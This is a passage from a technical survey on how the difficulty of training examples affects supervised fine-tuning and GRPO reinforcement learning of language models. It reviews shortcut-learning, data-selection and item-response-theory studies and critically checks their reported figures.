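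The networks used only the simplest number. When Shah and colleagues shuffled all the other numbers between examples, the predictions stayed the same. When they shuffled the simplest number, accuracy fell to chance. They also joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could learn to tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the digits were absent.

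Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to the bandit case, because the simple rule was sometimes wrong. The simplest number predicted the right answer only 95% of the time, while the others, now with seven bands, still predicted it every time. The networks still relied on the simplest number and got about 95% of new examples right. They got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. Networks of the same kind trained without that number learned the complex pattern and reached 100%. A network can therefore reach a low training loss without learning the better rule, even when the data contains exceptions to the simple one.

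These were small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, and Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of cut-offs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines it more rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Neither definition establishes what is simple for a language model already trained on a large body of text. Copying the name that appears most often in a long history may well be easier for such a model than working out which of 20 names appears least, but this is a guess. Exceptions to the simple rule also make up about 18% of decisions in the easy bandit set, compared with 5% in Shah and colleagues' data, so training on the bandit set puts more pressure on a network to learn something beyond that rule.

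### Training on ambiguous examples

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) compared easy and difficult examples from the same dataset. They trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer on each pass through the data. They called an example easy to learn if this probability stayed high, hard to learn if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it went up and down a lot.

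They then trained new copies of the model on a third of the data at a time. The main dataset was WinoGrande, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words. They also tested the models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles written by other researchers.

| Training examples | WinoGrande accuracy | Winograd Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
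| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

On the older puzzles, a model trained on the ambiguous third did better than one trained on everything, and the easiest third gave the worst result. This is cleaner evidence about difficulty than the bandit experiment provides, because every third contained the same number of examples of the same task. It is less clear that the easy examples taught a shortcut. The model trained on them also did worst on WinoGrande itself, where a shortcut should have kept working, so they may simply have taught it less. (The creators of WinoGrande had filtered its test problems to remove ones that simple patterns could solve, though, so a shortcut might have failed there too.)

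When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, or less, it performed at chance. Training on random samples of the same size worked, except at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training work, and the model then did better on WinoGrande than one trained on a random sample. On the older puzzles, it did the same or slightly worse. Easy examples seem to have helped the model start learning, even though they weren't the best source of general skill.

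The comparison with bandits is loose, because Swayamdipta and colleagues measured difficulty by how a particular model responded to each example, while Nie and colleagues set it by the gap and the number of arms. An easy bandit run can contain decisions that are ambiguous to a model, such as the round in which UCB goes back to a poor arm. Many of the hard-to-learn examples in *Dataset Cartography* also turned out to be mislabeled, whereas UCB always applies its rule correctly, however hard the problem.

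### Shortcuts in recent fine-tuning experiments

More recent work shows that fine-tuned language models also learn shortcuts, but less predictably than the disagreement argument implies. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on data containing artificial patterns. Each pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and the models were then tested on a wider range of problems. The models trained with 90% often did worse than those trained with 10%, but in some cases accuracy barely changed or even rose, so the share of exceptions can't be the only factor.

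The kind of pattern may explain part of this. A model could learn some of the patterns and still work out the answer. In one arithmetic task, for instance, every correct solution contained a particular word, which a model could learn to add while still doing the sum. In another task, the correct response in the affected examples was always "no answer", so a model could skip the reading. Accuracy on that task fell sharply when the pattern became common. "Repeat the winner" resembles the second case because it completely replaces UCB's calculation.

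*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that answer questions about videos. On one test, fine-tuning made a model better at answering from the question text alone, but the model also gained more from the video than before. On Perception Test, its accuracy from the text alone rose by 17.0 points, while its accuracy with the video was no higher than the original model's, so the text shortcut had replaced much of what the model used to gain from the video. The training data had already been filtered for questions a model could answer without the video, so removing examples that look too easy may not be enough.

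In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the shortcut agreed with the right answer throughout training, so d was zero. The models learned to write out intermediate steps that contained a misleading signal, such as whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position. When the signal no longer matched the answer, the models' predictions often followed the signal, so their errors came at least partly from the shortcut and not just from the difficulty of the new problems.

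None of these experiments used bandits, where a model's choices also determine what it sees next. A model that keeps choosing an early winner stops collecting the evidence that would show whether another option is better. A shortcut that disagrees with UCB on only a few decisions could therefore do more damage in a bandit problem than the same share of errors would do on separate questions.

### What this implies for mixing easy and hard problems

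If easy data encourages one shortcut and hard data another, a mixture should make both less useful. In the noise-free calculation, "repeat the winner" and "pick the arm tried least" each agree with UCB about half the time when the mixture contains equal numbers of decisions from the two bandit sets. Equal numbers of runs would not balance the shortcuts, because the hard runs are longer. With 50 runs of each, "pick the arm tried least" would agree with UCB on 68% of decisions and "repeat the winner" on 32%.

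Even with an equal mixture, a model can learn a shortcut if the two sets are easy to tell apart, as Nie and colleagues' sets are. It could learn to repeat the winner with videos and try the least-tried item with clothes, which would agree with UCB on about 82% of the decisions. To prevent this, a developer could combine each gap with both numbers of arms and both kinds of item. The model would then have to estimate the gap from the rewards, which is much closer to what UCB requires.

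Varied exceptions might also help with shortcuts the developer hasn't thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns that affect models answering questions about pictures. Fine-tuning on artificial examples improved the models' results on patterns that weren't in the training data. This is encouraging, but the models may have improved by learning to use more of the picture, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a bandit problem.

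A developer could test the disagreement argument using only easy problems. If she kept only the first 100 rounds of each easy run and generated three times as many runs, she would still have 15,000 decisions, but UCB would differ from "repeat the winner" on about 32% of them instead of 18%. If the argument is right, a model trained on these shortened runs should explore more than one trained on the full runs, at least within the first 100 rounds, where both models have trained on histories of the right length.

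## Choosing the difficulty of examples for supervised fine-tuning

A developer can calculate how often a shortcut would match UCB because UCB is a formula. In most supervised fine-tuning, she has only a collection of questions with worked answers, so she must estimate how hard each question is before choosing which ones to use. Researchers have found easy, medium and hard examples to be best in different experiments. They measured difficulty in different ways and trained on very different amounts of data, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

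### Ways to measure difficulty

When a program generates the problems, the developer can judge their difficulty by the program's settings, such as the number of arms in a bandit problem or the number of steps in a calculation. She knows these settings exactly, but they don't always track difficulty. Chen and colleagues pointed out that in Gaussian bandits, a setting that looks harder may not be.

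Human ratings are the traditional measure of difficulty for questions that people wrote. Some datasets record each question's school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, or the kind of thinking required, on a scale from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument.

Solution length takes less computation to measure, because a program only has to count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the worked answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it as their main measure of difficulty in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*. To check it, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each problem in OpenMath, a large set of mathematics problems, 32 times. The model succeeded less often on problems with longer worked solutions. But a solution can also be long because its writer was wordy. According to *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026),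 filtering examples by a language model's difficulty ratings often works better than filtering by length.

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed, so it measures difficulty for that model only. Estimating it takes many attempts per problem, and it can't distinguish between problems the model always fails.

The model's loss on the correct answer can be measured without having the model attempt the problem, but it also depends on wording, and unusual phrasing raises the loss even on an easy question. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured loss only on the first 100 tokens of each solution, where a model usually restates the problem. The original model's loss on these tokens was a poor guide to difficulty, but it became a much better one after they shifted the model's weights in a random direction, up to the point where the rise in loss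 stopped accelerating. However, they judged this against difficulty labels from another language model, so the result shows only that the two measures agree.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ:

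P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (β), the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A program searches for the values of θ and β that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

The Rasch model helps most when different test-takers have answered different questions, because a question that only strong test-takers attempted would otherwise look too easy. When everyone has answered every question, the model ranks questions in the same order as a simple count of correct answers.

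### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to language models in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of thousands of models' scores on standard tests. They then sorted the questions in each dataset by estimated difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins.

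| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert multiple choice | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MATH | Competition problems | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

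The difficulty ranking barely changed when Kordi and colleagues repeated the estimate with a random quarter of the models (rank correlations of 0.998 or higher). Two newer Qwen models not used in the estimates also did worse as the bins got harder. More elaborate versions of item response theory, which allow for lucky guesses and careless errors, worked less well. One rated questions that no model could answer as moderately difficult.

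Human ratings were only weakly related to these estimates. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was in the easiest bin.

Across the datasets, most correlations between human measures and model difficulty were weaker than 0.3. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, but neither measure was reliable elsewhere. The number of steps had almost no correlation with difficulty in MATH (−0.08), and longer answers went with slightly easier questions in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The MATH figures cover only problems from that dataset's top difficulty level, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

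Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with the untrained model's. Gains shrank as the test questions moved further in difficulty from the training questions. Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, did well on other easy questions but much worse on those from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On BBH, training it on the hardest questions lowered its scores on easy ones below the untrained model's. Larger models scored higher overall, but the pattern was similar at every size.

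Results varied considerably by dataset. Training on ARC changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, what the Qwen models learned carried over moderately well between difficulty levels, while what the Llama models learned mostly didn't.

A few features of the experiment may have exaggerated the failures. The training sets were tiny, the smallest having about 76 questions, and the models went through them five times. The untrained model also already gets most of the questions in the easy bins right, so training can more easily lower the score there than raise it. Kordi and colleagues capped answers at 256 new tokens in the evaluations, which is short for competition mathematics, so some changes in score may come from changes in answer length.

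The MATH results have another problem. Training on the dataset's own solutions made every model considerably worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by a Qwen or Llama model. Problems that these models never solved seem to have kept their original solutions. Most of these problems would be in the hardest bins, so those bins would contain more of the harmful solutions.

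Even so, these results cast doubt on training only on the easiest or only on the hardest questions. Kordi and colleagues didn't train on mixtures of bins, so they can't say how much a mixture would have helped.

### The best difficulty depends on the amount of data

In a simpler first comparison, Liu and colleagues divided three datasets into thirds by the length of the worked solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on each third. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MATH-500 for the two mathematics datasets and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for the science dataset.

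| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1 | **68.3** | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | **71.7** | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | **53.4** | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The hard third of the examples did not give the best result on any dataset. The easy third did best on two, but its margins could be noise, since the 1.6-point lead on OpenMath amounts to eight problems out of 500. The clear results are that the medium third did best on OpenR1-Math and the hard third did poorly on OpenScience. "Easy" means easy compared with the rest of the same dataset, so the easy third of one dataset could be harder than the medium third of another.

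They next trained on subsets of OpenR1-Math of several sizes, each time removing either the longest or the shortest tenth of the solutions. Removing the longest solutions helped when there was little data but hurt when there was more, while removing the shortest helped with more data.

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted OpenMath solutions into seven bands, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each band they drew training sets of eight sizes, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples, and fine-tuned both a 1.5-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model on every set. They averaged the results over three mathematics tests. Three patterns emerged:

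- At a fixed number of examples, scores rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell.
- The best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew. Easy data stopped bringing improvements sooner than hard data did.
- The stronger model benefited from a wider range of difficulty.

The same trends appeared with a Llama model, with science questions, and with two other measures of difficulty. When Liu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the 72-billion-parameter model failed to solve them, the best small training sets came from problems with a failure rate below 25%, and the best large ones from problems with a rate between 25% and 50%. When they sorted by the base model's loss, which went up to 2.2, the best range rose from 0.6–0.8 for small sets to 1.2–1.4 for large ones. Even the largest training sets therefore worked best at medium difficulty, which resembles Swayamdipta and colleagues'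 finding that models learned more from ambiguous examples than from those at either extreme.

These results are for sets with the same number of examples, but a hard set of that size takes far more computing to train on, because a solution in the hardest band has at least 16 times as many tokens as one in the easiest. A developer with a fixed amount of computing would be choosing between a small hard set and a much larger easy one, and easy data would look better in that comparison than it does here.

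### The synthetic arithmetic experiments

Real problems differ in more than difficulty, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems with a chosen number of operations. In one example, a travel backpack contains 7 calculators, a larger pack contains 8 times as many, and the number of hole punchers in a rucksack is 22 times the sum of those two numbers. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 8 × 7 gives 10, the sum is 7 + 10 = 17, and the answer, 22 × 17, is 6.

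They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems at each level from 2 to 8 operations, so that its starting ability was known. They then fine-tuned each copy of this model on problems with one fixed number of operations and tested it on 50 problems at every level from 2 to 20. They repeated the experiment with a weaker model trained only on problems with 2 to 6 operations. All the earlier patterns reappeared more clearly, and the stronger starting model did best with harder training problems.

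A model fine-tuned on relatively easy problems improved on easy tests but got worse on harder ones. A model fine-tuned on too few very hard problems got worse on tests of every difficulty. As the number of examples grew, training on hard problems began to improve scores on hard tests, while training on easy problems still improved them little.

The damage from easy data resembles what Kordi and colleagues found on real questions. The easiest training problems in Liu and colleagues' comparison had 6 operations. The model could already practise such problems before fine-tuning, so the extra training mostly narrowed the range of problems it did well on.

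### The two gaps and the bound behind them

Liu and colleagues describe the two failures as gaps, which are different from the gap between two arms. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new examples of the same kind. It is large when the training examples are too hard or too few for the model to learn from. The extrapolation gap is the further loss in performance when the test problems are of a different kind, and it is large when the training problems are much easier than the test problems. Harder data should widen the generalisation gap and narrow the extrapolation gap, so the best difficulty is intermediate. More data shrinks only the generalisation gap, so the best difficulty increases with the amount of data.

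To support this account, they use a PAC-Bayesian bound, a kind of theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new examples. With high probability:

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √((KL + log(1/δ) + 2.5 × log(n) + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × TV

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible loss on one example, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The argument goes in three steps:

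1. Start with the loss on the training examples, which the developer can measure.
2. Add an allowance for new examples of the same kind. KL measures how far training has moved the model from where it started. (Strictly, the theorem compares probability distributions over models before and after training.) A model that has changed a lot could have fitted accidental details of its examples, so the allowance grows with KL and shrinks as n grows.
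3. Add an allowance for test problems of a different kind. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training source and the test source assign to any one set of problems. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose both models fit their training data perfectly, C is 1 and δ is 5%. The hard set requires a bigger change to the model but looks more like the test.

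| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 100 | 1,000 |
| TV | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bound with 1,000 examples | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92 |
| Bound with 100,000 examples | 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53 | 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27 |

With 1,000 examples the easy set has the lower bound, and with 100,000 the hard set does.

The theorem supports this explanation only loosely. It only sets a ceiling on the loss, so a training set with a lower ceiling can still do worse. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum, but the negative logarithm used in training has none. The theorem doesn't imply that hard data needs a larger KL, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is their interpretation.

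The third term fits their synthetic experiment badly. They trained at a single number of operations and tested equally on 19 levels, so any training level from 2 to 20 matches one nineteenth of the test. The total variation is then 18/19, or about 0.95, whichever level they choose. For a model trained on problems with 6 operations, total variation is the same whether the test problems have 7 operations or 20, so it can't explain why harder training data helps on harder tests. The two gaps still describe the results sensibly, but the evidence for them comes from the test scores, not the theorem.

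The first gap in the OpenMath results is also open to some doubt, because those models saw each example only once and so had less opportunity to memorise it. With batches of 64, a set of 1,000 examples gives only 16 weight updates. Some of the poor results from small, hard sets could therefore come from too little training rather than poor generalisation. Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, but this is more plausible for the synthetic runs, in which the models went through the data three times.

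### The older case for easy data

The best-known argument for easy data predates both studies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, wanted to know how to train a model on problems that are too difficult for people to label reliably. They gave models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions from ARC, MMLU, GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require several facts. They summarised the results with a measure called the supervision gap recovered:

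supervision gap recovered = (score with easy data − score with no data) / (score with hard data − score with no data)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. For Llama 2 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, this share was between 72% and 100% across six human measures of difficulty.

These percentages are very uncertain. Their margins of error were ±59 points for MMLU, ±60 for GSM8K and ±93 for StrategyQA, because each test had only a few hundred hard questions and the gap used as the denominator was often small. Only the ARC results were reasonably precise, and only on some measures.

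Most of the main results came from putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, so the word "training" is also misleading here. When Hase and colleagues did change the model's weights, they used 160 examples, enough for about 12 updates. Easy data still recovered 70% or more of the gap on three of the four datasets, and apparently less on GSM8K. Even the smallest training set Liu and colleagues used was far larger than 160 examples, and on their account easy data should do best when there are so few.

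Hase and colleagues believe that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. The GSM8K scores support this. Llama 2 70B got 4.8% of the questions right with no examples and 56.2% with eight, and eight worked problems can't have taught it arithmetic. This explanation doesn't apply when a model needs to learn an unfamiliar procedure, such as adding an exploration bonus to an average. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on 802 simpler instances of procedural tasks improved Qwen models' results on harder instances with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

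The results of Kordi and colleagues conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they appear to, because the two studies compared different things. Hase and colleagues compared easy data with hard data, so easy data can recover 100% of the gap even when neither kind helps much. They also sorted questions mainly by human ratings. If those ratings are a poor guide to difficulty for models, a set of questions from the lower grades contains many that are hard for a model, and it works more like a mixture of easy and hard questions. The ratings can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with one measure based on models' own performance. They also found that easy data recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty was large. On college science questions, examples from eighth grade recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third grade 57%.

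Hase and colleagues' other argument is that labeling hard questions takes longer and requires experts, who still make mistakes. They cite a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts were right at most 72% of the time. They ran two tests, using small classifiers trained on the internal activations of Llama 2 70B. In one, they assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, and found that spending a fixed budget on easy examples gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In the other, they assumed that hard examples are mislabeled twice as often, and found that easy data gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

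Both two-to-one ratios are assumptions. To support the cost ratio, they point out that their MMLU subset contains 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions, but the number of questions in a test is weak evidence of what each one cost to write. The general argument is stronger than the specific ratios, because the newer studies mostly used existing answers, which cost nothing.

This consideration matters less for bandit problems, where UCB gives reliable answers with very little compute at every difficulty level. Some oracles need much more compute. For instance, a program that solves scheduling problems exactly may need hours for a large one, and a developer who stops the search early will get some wrong answers.

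### Hard examples against a random sample

Comparing only easy and hard data leaves out the simplest option, picking examples at random. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) used five difficulty scores to pick the hardest examples from three sets of everyday-reasoning questions, then trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on selections ranging from 1% to 75% of the data. Random samples of the same size were consistently competitive and often the best.

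The danger was greatest with few examples. Pandia and colleagues also selected from a varied collection of 50,000 instructions, where 1% is 500 examples. OLMo 2 scored 47.4% on BBH after training on a random 1%, but 11.5% after training on the 1% with the highest perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the text). With 5% of the data, selecting by perplexity gave 47.2%. Selecting the examples on which the model's confidence varied most during training led to a similar collapse (7.5%), but selecting by either of two other difficulty scores gave results above 45%.

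Pandia and colleagues think that selecting examples by difficulty score fails because the selected examples resemble each other. They grouped the training examples by the model's internal representation of them and measured how closely each selection matched the mix of groups in the full data. Selections that matched better produced more accurate models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in absolute value. Part of this correlation comes from pooling selections of different sizes, since larger selections resemble the full data more and also train better models.

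In a direct test, taking one random example from each group gave results at least as good as random sampling on most of the question sets. On the varied collection, this method often did better than random sampling. With 25% of the data, it reached 40.2% on a programming test, against 37.5% for a random sample, but with 5% it trailed by almost five points. Taking the hardest example from each group brought no improvement.

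*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found something similar with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions for them. Training on grade-school arithmetic and training on very difficult mathematics gave final average scores within two points of each other. Both generally did worse than training on a set of mixed difficulty.

The strongest recent result in favour of hard data comes from Jin and colleagues. Their method estimates the difficulty of each problem, drops the easier group from each source, and then picks a varied selection from the rest. With 5,000 examples it matched OpenThoughts-Math, a carefully filtered set of 89,000, and with 7,500 it did 2.5% better. This may still be consistent with the rule that small budgets favour easier data, because dropping the easier group leaves plenty of medium problems. Jin and colleagues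 also changed the variety of the examples and the model that wrote the solutions, among other things, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from difficulty.

### A procedure for choosing

Finding the right difficulty efficiently is still an open problem, according to Liu and colleagues, and none of these papers gives it. A developer can narrow it down in four steps.

Difficulty is best measured on the model being trained, because school grades and leaderboard estimates describe difficulty for students or other models. A direct way to do this is to have the model attempt each problem several times. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, used 16 attempts and kept the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time. Sixteen attempts give only a rough estimate, because a problem that the model solves 5% of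 the time has a 44% chance of never being solved in 16 tries. The estimate is accurate enough to sort problems into three or four broad bands of difficulty, but not ten narrow ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers can keep problems that the model never solves, because the training answers don't come from the model. For optimal-behaviour fine-tuning, the equivalent of a pass rate is how often the model already picks the oracle's action before fine-tuning. Developers should calculate this rate separately for early rounds, late rounds, and rounds in which the oracle explores.

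The choice of difficulty should take into account how many examples the budget allows at each level, counting both producing the answers and training on them. A budget of 100 million training tokens covers 200,000 solutions of 500 tokens each, or about 5,600 solutions of 18,000 tokens. When an algorithm serves as the oracle, producing the answers may take negligible compute, but the prompts still use training tokens. If every decision comes with its raw history, a run of 1,000 rounds uses about 11 times as many tokens as a run of 300, since it has 3.3 times as many decisions and the average history is 3.3 times as long. If the budget allows only a few hundred hard examples, medium ones are the safer choice.

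**Labels are worth checking, starting with the hardest problems.** Selecting problems that a model fails also selects broken ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) collected problems that a Qwen model had failed in 64 attempts, and found that some were incomplete or referred to a figure that didn't exist. It kept only the problems for which a stronger model's majority answer over three runs matched the official one. This also removes valid problems that the stronger model can't solve, so the remaining set is easier than it looks. Broken problems can be rare, though. Kordi and colleagues found five wrong labels in the hardest GSM8K bin, under 4% of the labels in that bin.

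*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) warns that when a model solves a hard question only occasionally, its few correct answers may not reflect sound reasoning. If the training solutions are written by a model, someone should read a sample of those for hard problems. The harm from MATH's original solutions suggests that style matters too.

When an algorithm supplies the answers, the developer should confirm that the prompt contains all the information the algorithm used, and that exact ties don't produce contradictory answers to the same history.

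A small comparison can help in choosing the difficulty. It should include an easy, a medium and a hard training set, plus a random sample from all levels, and each set should cost the same to produce and train on. The results should include separate scores for each difficulty level, before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise an improvement on hard problems can hide a loss on easy ones.

Small differences in score are weak evidence that one training set is better than another. With 1,000 test problems and scores around 60%, two equally good models can differ by about four points by chance alone, though by less if both tend to fail the same problems. Repeating each training run with a different random seed shows how much scores also vary because of randomness in training. If no set has a clear lead, the random sample is a good default.

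The comparison should use at least two set sizes, such as 1,000 and 4,000 examples, because a small trial is biased towards easy data. If the best difficulty is higher for the larger set, a full run with 50,000 examples will probably need harder problems than those that worked best in either trial.

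## Choosing the difficulty of tasks for reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can use problems that the model never solves, but in reinforcement learning the model learns only from its own attempts. It tries a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A problem gives the model both successes to repeat and failures to avoid only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

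### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Most of the recent studies of difficulty use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, choosing words partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
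3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* is one of several papers that give the formulas. Leaving out some terms that keep training stable, they are:

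advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

loss = −(advantage × log P(answer | question)), averaged over the group

The loss resembles the one in optimal-behaviour fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the answers itself and each answer is weighted by its advantage, which can be positive or negative.

If 2 answers out of 8 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 8 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. For a pass rate p and a group of N answers, this happens with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N:

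| Pass rate | Chance that 8 answers all score alike |
|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 43% |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% |

The formula treats very easy and very hard problems alike, but they aren't equally useful. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, it has almost no room to improve and will soon stop failing. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it could improve a great deal, and the pass rate would then move through the middle of the range, where nearly every group contains both successes and failures. The risk is that the model never starts to improve on the hard problem, or that its rare successes are flukes. A fluke on a hard problem gets more weight than a sound solution to a medium one, because a correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 when it is the only one out of 8, compared with +1 when half of the answers are correct.

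### The case for the hardest tenth

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) reports that training on the hardest tenth of the examples gives gains of "up to 47%", against 3–15% for the easiest tenth. Before GRPO, each model attempted every training problem, 5 times for GSM8K and 10 times for a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them. The hardest tenth had the lowest success rates, so both the examples in it and the cut-off depend on the model and the dataset. The paper compares this set with the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the middle, and a random tenth. Every run had 1,000 updates, each using 8 answers to one problem.

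The gains are percentage points of test accuracy, not relative improvements:

| Test | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | **34.2** | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | **39.4** | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | **37.3** | 36.2 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | **13.6** | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | **22.4** | 12.5 |
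| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | **32.8** | 28.8 |

The 47% doesn't match any figure in the paper's tables. The largest gain there is 40.3 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The 3–15% range for easy examples covers only the three GSM8K rows above and leaves out Phi-4's 29.6 points on shuffled objects and Llama's 36.5 points on GSM8K.

The hard set came first in every row, but on GSM8K it beat the random set by only 1 to 5 points. So the GSM8K results mainly show that easy examples are bad, and much less that hard ones are especially good. The shuffled-objects results are weaker evidence, because a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems.

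Pikus and colleagues explain the results by counting the useful updates, those in which the 8 answers didn't all get the same score. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34.1% of updates were useful for the hard set and 3.7% for the easy set. Llama was weaker at the start, and 20.9% of its updates on the easy set were useful, which would explain why its easy set did almost as well as its hard one (36.5 points against 40.3). Across all runs, the share of useful updates accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the gains. Other factors must also matter, since on GSM8K the random set beat the medium set for all three models in the table despite having fewer useful updates. The random set may have benefited from its greater variety, as in Pandia and colleagues' supervised experiments.

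They also tested whether the gains extended to AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, but only with Qwen3-4B and only on 15 problems. The measure was pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in 8 attempts. The hard-trained model solved 6 problems, the original, easy-trained and random-trained models each solved 5, and the medium-trained model solved 4. A difference of one problem is far too small to show that hard training generalises better.

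Qwen3-4B could solve a third of the AIME competition problems within 8 attempts, yet it must have failed at least 34% of a grade-school arithmetic test before training, since its score rose by 34 points. Many of those failures probably had little to do with arithmetic. The model may have reached its length limit before finishing, or given its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, some problems were in the "hard" set because of a habit that was easy to correct.

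### When harder problems made small models worse

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found the opposite with smaller models. They used four subjects from MATH, whose problems are rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on either levels 1–3 or all five levels, and tested them on all five.

| Model | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
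|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | **21.5%** | 18.7% |
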